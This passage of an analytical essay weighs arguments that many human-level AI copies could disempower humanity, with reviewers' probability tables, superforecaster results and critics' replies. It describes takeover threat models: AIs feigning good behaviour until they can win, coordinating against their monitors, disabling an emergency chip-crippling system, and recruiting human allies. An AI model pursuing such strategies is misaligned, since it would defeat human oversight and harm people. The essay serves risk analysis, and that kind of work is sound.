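To reduce the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law might forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and it might require them to record how they use their computing power. AIs that broke the rules could lose money or be banned from some kinds of business. The penalties would depend on how much the offence helped them gain power, even if it had not yet done any harm. The proposal has the advantage of making fines possible, because a court can fine an AI only if it owns something.

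They would also refuse AIs the right to copy themselves, since AIs that could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might no longer have enough reason to keep the peace. But Karnofsky's argument begins with companies making hundreds of millions of copies for profit, which this rule wouldn't prevent.

They also suggest making war worse for the AIs by building an emergency system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs seized power. They think this would hurt AIs much more than humans, because most ordinary computing doesn't need those chips. In the bargaining example, suppose the system raised the AIs' cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.3. Even with a 0.95 chance of winning, the AIs would then accept as little as 0.65. Humans could get up to 0.35, more than the 0.2 they would get by fighting now, so they would have less reason to strike first. However, the AIs would have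 a strong reason to disable the system before doing anything else.

### Deals with human-level AIs

The objection that AIs would prefer trade is much stronger against Karnofsky than against Bostrom. A superintelligence might be almost certain to win while losing almost nothing, and would then accept a deal only if it got nearly everything. Goldstein leaves such AIs out of his analysis and compares them to humans stepping on anthills. One commenter on the LessWrong introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* said that you can't negotiate with a hurricane, and had always pictured AI doom as that sort of disaster.

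Human-level AIs would be less likely than superintelligent ones to win a war against humanity, and they would have more to lose, since they would depend on human workers and people could bomb their servers. Because they might lose, the weaker AIs that Karnofsky assumes would have more reason to make a deal.

Carlsmith's framework leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, an employee whose job was worth 1 to her would steal ten million dollars only if her chance of success was above 70 per cent. If a pay rise made the job worth 7, she would need a chance above 90 per cent, and if it made the job worth 10 or more, she would never steal. Paying AIs might work in the same way, provided that they want things we can offer.

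Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that he wouldn't plan on a compromise with AIs that were able to defeat us entirely. That is reasonable if they are nearly certain to win with few losses. But the objection is about AIs that aren't able to defeat us in that sense, such as those with a 60 per cent chance of winning a ruinous war.

Karnofsky can give a better answer by pointing to the growth in the AIs' numbers. In his scenario, the AIs behave well while their numbers are increasing, so for years an AI that trades because it prefers peace would look the same as one that trades until it can win. Peace might also last without doing humans much good. As the AIs' chance of winning rose, they could ask for a larger share each year, and people would be wise to agree each time. Karnofsky wouldn't call this defeat, because nobody would be killed or enslaved. But humans could end up with very little power,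 as in gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith's worry about sharing power with AIs that we can't beat applies here too.

People who expect peace can reply that the AIs would have trouble trusting each other too. If some AIs joined together to take everything humans owned, they would have to divide it, and the weaker members might wonder whether they would be next. Hanson makes the same point about short people who kill the tall ones. Most of the AIs would be safer under a law that protected everybody's property. The argument is much weaker if the AIs are copies that all want the same thing, because they would have nothing to divide.

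The same lack of trust could make it harder for AIs to recruit human allies. Karnofsky suggests that they might promise to treat their helpers better once they are in charge. Even if the AIs meant it, their helpers couldn't enforce the promise afterwards. People sometimes accept such offers anyway. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of the local troops in Cortés's war against the Aztecs, received privileges from the Spanish Crown that most other native peoples didn't get, but Spanish officials and settlers eroded many of them over the following generations.

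## How reviewers, forecasters and critics have judged the argument

Carlsmith's report has received the most detailed published reviews of any version of this argument. His employer, Open Philanthropy, asked other researchers to review a draft and estimate the probability of each of its six premises. Twelve of the reviews are public, and another reviewer, an economist, declined to publish theirs.

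### The commissioned reviews

The table shows eleven of the twelve. Each figure is conditional on the premises to its left being true, and the rows are ordered from most to least pessimistic about disempowerment. The last row gives the results of a separate exercise with forecasters.

| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Safe systems much harder | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
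|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
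| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 median | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

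The eleven reviewers' median estimate for disempowerment is 50 per cent, slightly above Carlsmith's 40. But their median for the whole argument is 2 per cent, less than half of his original 5. Several already worked on AI risk, so the group is not representative of expert opinion in general.

The disempowerment column gives the probability of disempowerment if the damage in the column before it occurs. The anonymous engineer puts the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 10 per cent, and the chance that disempowerment would follow at 90 per cent. Aschenbrenner's figures are 65 and 20. Multiplying the two columns gives 9 per cent for the engineer and 13 for Aschenbrenner, so they nearly agree. The same calculation gives 26 per cent for Carlsmith, 15 for Garfinkel, 20 for Tarsney, and more than 70 for Wallace, Lifland and Kokotajlo.

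Aschenbrenner, then a young economist, gave the reasons most relevant to human-level AI. He thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily, because they would have better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AIs, unless AI improved itself explosively or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. Levinstein, a philosopher, wanted Carlsmith to say more about the balance between aligned and misaligned AIs, and about human advantages that don't come from intelligence. Karnofsky's argument needs an answer to both, since it assumes nearly all the AIs are on one side.

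On the pessimistic side, Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways not to get a useful one. Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with him on *AI 2027*, objected that the report makes safety look like the default by estimating the chance of catastrophe step by step. Lifland would rather ask how the world could reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, and reaching one is harder when many groups can build dangerous AI.

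Wallace, a philosopher of physics, doubted that we could learn to build such capable systems without also learning a lot about their goals. Tarsney, also a philosopher, was somewhat more hopeful than Carlsmith that people would avoid a trillion-dollar failure. He also raised the possibility that AIs would take power that humans ought to have given them anyway.

Garfinkel's review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, explains why he found it hard to put a number on disempowerment. He could picture everyone being killed or imprisoned, but was unsure what else counted as disempowerment or how the world would get there. People might lose a little control to AIs each year, or lose all of it in one disaster, and he thought this difference affected whether they could change course in time. Carlsmith replied that he put most weight on two routes, one in which some group of AIs gains a decisive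 strategic advantage and another in which misaligned systems around the world all gain power within a few years without coordinating. He was more hopeful about slower versions, because people would have time to notice.

Garfinkel disagreed mainly about whether safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones. He gave the example of exploding trousers, which anyone could make by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but which no sensible way of making trousers would produce by accident. Planes, however, crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. He thought it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like a crashing plane or exploding trousers.

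He leaned towards the trousers because a personal assistant trained by rewarding good behaviour would have to make clumsy attempts at world conquest before it became good at conquest, and people would presumably punish those attempts. Carlsmith replied that he worried much less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about an AI that behaves well because it is waiting for a better chance. This is a good reply, but it makes the danger depend on a particular kind of deception. Carlsmith admitted that he would feel much better if he knew such deception would never occur.

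Garfinkel also pointed out that the tasks in Carlsmith's definition, such as engineering, are mostly the work of large networks rather than individuals. Thousands of people and many programs developed the International Space Station, for example. If AIs take over such work as a loose network, power-seeking might come from how they interact, even if no single AI seeks power. Garfinkel was more optimistic about that case, partly because keeping humans at key points in the network would be more useful, and Carlsmith agreed. Karnofsky's population of AIs is much more worrying if it acts as a coordinated force than if it works as a loose network.

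### Soares and the weight of quality

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, is missing from the table because he used a shorter version of the argument with three premises. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gives the premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. He thought that was probably too low, and most of his hope came from the chance that advanced AI would take longer than he expected.

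Soares thinks sufficiently good thinking is nearly all an AI needs for a decisive strategic advantage. His main example is microscopic machines that spread unnoticed until they are in everyone's blood, then kill everyone at once. He also doubts that quantity can replace quality, and says he could do much more with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers than with a million hours by six-year-olds.

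This comparison weakens Karnofsky's argument less than it seems to, because the AI copies he describes are already as good as trained engineers. But they would all fail at a job that needs someone far better than an engineer, and building Soares's microscopic machines may be such a job.

Carlsmith replied that takeover stories get harder to tell without such machines, engineered diseases or nearly unlimited hacking, because the AIs must then rely on persuasion, economic productivity or seizing ordinary weapons. Soares answered that hacking, biotechnology and the rest are easily enough for his argument. That may be true of the AIs he has in mind, but human-level AIs would have to rely mainly on the routes that Carlsmith finds harder to believe.

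Soares and Kokotajlo both suspected that splitting the argument into steps had lowered the resulting probability. Kokotajlo's six probabilities, for example, multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent.

### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly done well in forecasting competitions. Good Judgment, a company that organises their forecasts, asked 21 of them, some of whom were also AI experts, to review Carlsmith's report. They answered almost the same questions as the earlier reviewers, plus one about whether multiplying the probabilities of many steps had made their answer too low.

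Each superforecaster first answered alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where a few others joined in, and made their final revisions in May 2023. The table shows the medians of everyone's final answers.

The superforecasters' answers imply a 42 per cent chance that Carlsmith's first three premises are all true, twice his own figure. But they thought further escalation less likely than he did, giving only a 5 per cent chance that if AIs caused a trillion dollars of damage, they would go on to disempower humanity.

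Their six medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent. Combining their first four with Carlsmith's numbers for disempowerment and catastrophe gives about 4 per cent, close to his original estimate. So they disagreed with him mainly about whether dangerous AI would win and whether its victory would be a catastrophe, and much less about whether people would build it.

Their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1 per cent, about five times the product of their median estimates for the separate premises. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because medians of separate questions needn't multiply to the median of the total, but it fits the worry that long chains of premises give answers that are too low. On a separate question, they gave a 40 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6 per cent chance that it would get out of control and cause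 an existential catastrophe by 2200.

Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, toward the superforecasters' estimates. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' raw numbers on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He also considered the last premise largely a matter of ethics, which gave him less reason to defer to them. He moved somewhat because the exercise added to the evidence that superforecasters generally give lower numbers than he does, even after studying the arguments.

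A larger study offers a partial check on their judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast and debate risks to humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12 per cent. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

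Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, for instance, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which few in either group had expected so soon. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts of AI progress, but it is little evidence about who would win a conflict, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

### What Karnofsky's readers said

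Karnofsky's essay received no commissioned reviews, but readers discussed it at length on the EA Forum and LessWrong. They most often asked why AIs built for different purposes would want the same thing. Karnofsky repeated that he had only considered what would happen if they did. He added that if similar methods produced all the AIs, it seemed reasonably likely that they would share goals or find it easier to work with each other than with humans. He said he would feel "extremely nervous" if his main reason for feeling safe were that AIs able and willing to defeat humanity wouldn't manage to cooperate.

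One reader made a better objection than simple disbelief, arguing that if AIs can easily plot together, it is probably also easy to catch them. Companies will use AI to watch their AIs, and any method that lets AIs trust each other will probably help the people watching them too. Karnofsky had suggested that AIs could email one another, and the reader asked whether he could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans.

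Karnofsky answered an earlier version of this point by saying that experts don't agree that such oversight will work, but he doesn't seem to have answered the question about email. The Hugging Face break-in suggests a partial answer, which is that easy detection helps only if somebody is looking. The agents' messages were on OpenAI's own systems, where people could have read them, but the attack went ahead anyway.

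Another reader checked the estimated number of copies without using Cotra's report. A language model usually goes through most of its training text once, and writing a word takes very roughly as much computing power as training on one. So the computing power used to train a model is enough to write about as much text as the model was trained on, give or take a factor of ten.

This gives a rough count of copies if we assume that a person's thinking amounts to 70 million words a year, or a little over two a second without a break. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If we treat each token as a word:

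15 trillion ÷ 70 million ≈ 210,000 copies for a year

That is close to the 160,000 copy-years derived from Epoch's figure for a very large training run, although the method is quite different. The reader thought developers could get at most 1,000 times more text than they had used for GPT-3, a 2020 model trained on about 300 billion tokens. At that limit, there would be about 4 million copies. The reader therefore expected the population to grow for a few years and then level off, while the copies got smarter.

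The reader also said the limit would matter less if developers trained on AI-written text or relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and generates its own data. Developers have since moved strongly towards reinforcement learning, so 4 million is no longer a convincing ceiling.

Others asked how the AIs would keep themselves running after killing everyone. One reader thought this would take anywhere from many thousands to a million robots. Another replied that the AIs could rely on existing chips and scrap metal for decades while they built whatever else they needed.

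One sceptic compared the AIs to slaves and said that slave revolts have historically failed. Most did, but in Haiti, enslaved people vastly outnumbered everyone else, and their revolt of 1791 led to an independent state. Karnofsky's argument also depends on numbers, so the Haitian revolt supports it more than the failed revolts weaken it.

### People who have AI as well

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben Edelman, then his student, objected that most takeover stories compare AIs with unaided humans. They expect people to have AI tools that are excellent at short tasks, such as writing code or analysing data, so an AI with long-term plans of its own would have to beat people equipped with those tools.

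Some critics think an AI's advantage would be small, because the world is too chaotic for extra intelligence to improve long-range plans very much. A chess player who sees twenty moves ahead beats one who sees ten, but nobody can predict politics that far ahead. Leading a country or a large company also seems to depend less on raw intelligence than solving mathematical problems does.

This objection is strong against a scenario with a single scheming genius, but less so against Karnofsky's, where the AIs don't need to plan better than people do. It also assumes that the tools are on our side, whereas in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs that people rely on are the ones that turn on them. Barak and Edelman could answer that a tool built only for short tasks has no long-term aims that would lead it to betray us. That is plausible for a program that checks code, but companies have been building AI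 agents that work alone for longer and longer because customers want them.

Barak, who later joined OpenAI to work on safety, went further in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), arguing that humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence if other AIs were helping people. Karnofsky could accept much of this, since both think the outcome depends on how much AI is on each side. They disagree about how much would be on humanity's side.

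Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish intelligence from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans get most of their power from technology, not from their brains. Grace's point about the Stone Age genius is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore care less about how intelligent AI becomes than about what people let it control. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, and people to keep making the important decisions.

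Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous AI would be given much power, because it would first have to prove itself reliable in less important jobs. Christiano's influence-seeking systems are a counterexample, since they would do those jobs well to get more important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this sort of deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce. The disagreement is then about whether developers would succeed before they gave AI control of anything vital.

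In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 charity donation experiment is evidence against this prediction, though giving money to charity is a mild case of acting against one's own interests.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that AI was already spreading much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies, because workers had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers' approval. That is good evidence about office work but weak evidence about armies and power grids, where officials can forbid such use.

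The two groups later published a list of points they agreed on, including that AIs should not control critical systems and that very strong general AI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology. So part of their disagreement is about timing.

### Thorstad's doubts

David Thorstad, the philosopher with the lowest total in the table, has criticised Carlsmith's report at length in the series "Exaggerating the Risks" on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He mainly objects to its account of why AI would be motivated to seek power. He thinks the argument depends on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power is useful for almost any goal, and that Carlsmith gives too little positive argument for this thesis.

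Thorstad has since extended the criticism to other writers. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examines two attempts to support the thesis mathematically, a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and 2021 work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Results of this type usually concern most of the goals an AI could have. Nobody chooses an AI's goals at random, so these results alone reveal little about the goals that training would produce.

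Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes it in the strong form the argument needs. An AI might find some extra money or computing power useful without having any reason to disempower humanity to get it.

Replying to criticism of his report, Carlsmith conceded that its discussion of instrumental convergence was one of its weakest parts. But he said that how people behave when power is easy to get seems quite compatible with the thesis, and that people without ethics or constraints are dangerous enough. His 2024 framework was partly an attempt to make the thesis more precise.

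None of this applies to Karnofsky's essay, which assumes the AIs are hostile. Thorstad's 0.5 per cent estimate for disempowerment does apply, because it is conditional on hostile AIs having done a trillion dollars of damage. The published summary of his review says only that he was sceptical that disempowerment would be permanent, a much shorter argument than the one he makes about motive.

### Official reports and company leaders

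Governments and AI companies now discuss loss of control openly, but they rarely make Karnofsky's argument. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In the report, the danger depends on particular abilities, such as working autonomously, and doesn't require superintelligence. According to the report, current systems lack these abilities but are improving at some of them, and experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. This view is closer to Carlsmith's low threshold than to Bostrom's position, although the number of AI copies isn't central to it.

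Public campaigns have mostly focused on superintelligence rather than human-level AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed it. The ban would cover AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could still run 300 million copies of a human-level AI.

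Company leaders also tend to associate the danger with AI that is above human level. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the risks of superintelligent systems could be catastrophic and that nobody should deploy them without a reliable way to control them. Amodei's "country of geniuses" comes closest to Karnofsky's population of copies, but the AIs in it are also far above human level.

### Estimates that have changed

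Some of the early claims no longer match their writers' later views. Carlsmith more than doubled his risk estimate within about a year of finishing *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and Karnofsky was more cautious in a 2023 interview than in his essay. In August 2022, Cotra, whose report supplied Karnofsky's figures, moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

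Aschenbrenner's view changed the most. He had given a 25 per cent chance that the dangerous systems Carlsmith described would be possible by 2070. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays, he called it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Timing accounted for much of some reviewers' scepticism but almost none of others'. If we set the first premise to 100 per cent and leave the rest unchanged, Aschenbrenner's total rises from 0.5 per cent to 2 per cent, and Garfinkel's from 0.4 per cent to a little over 1 per cent. Wallace's rises from about 2 per cent to 17 per cent, because he thought such systems very unlikely by 2070 but quite dangerous if they came. Thorstad's barely changes, at about one in three million.
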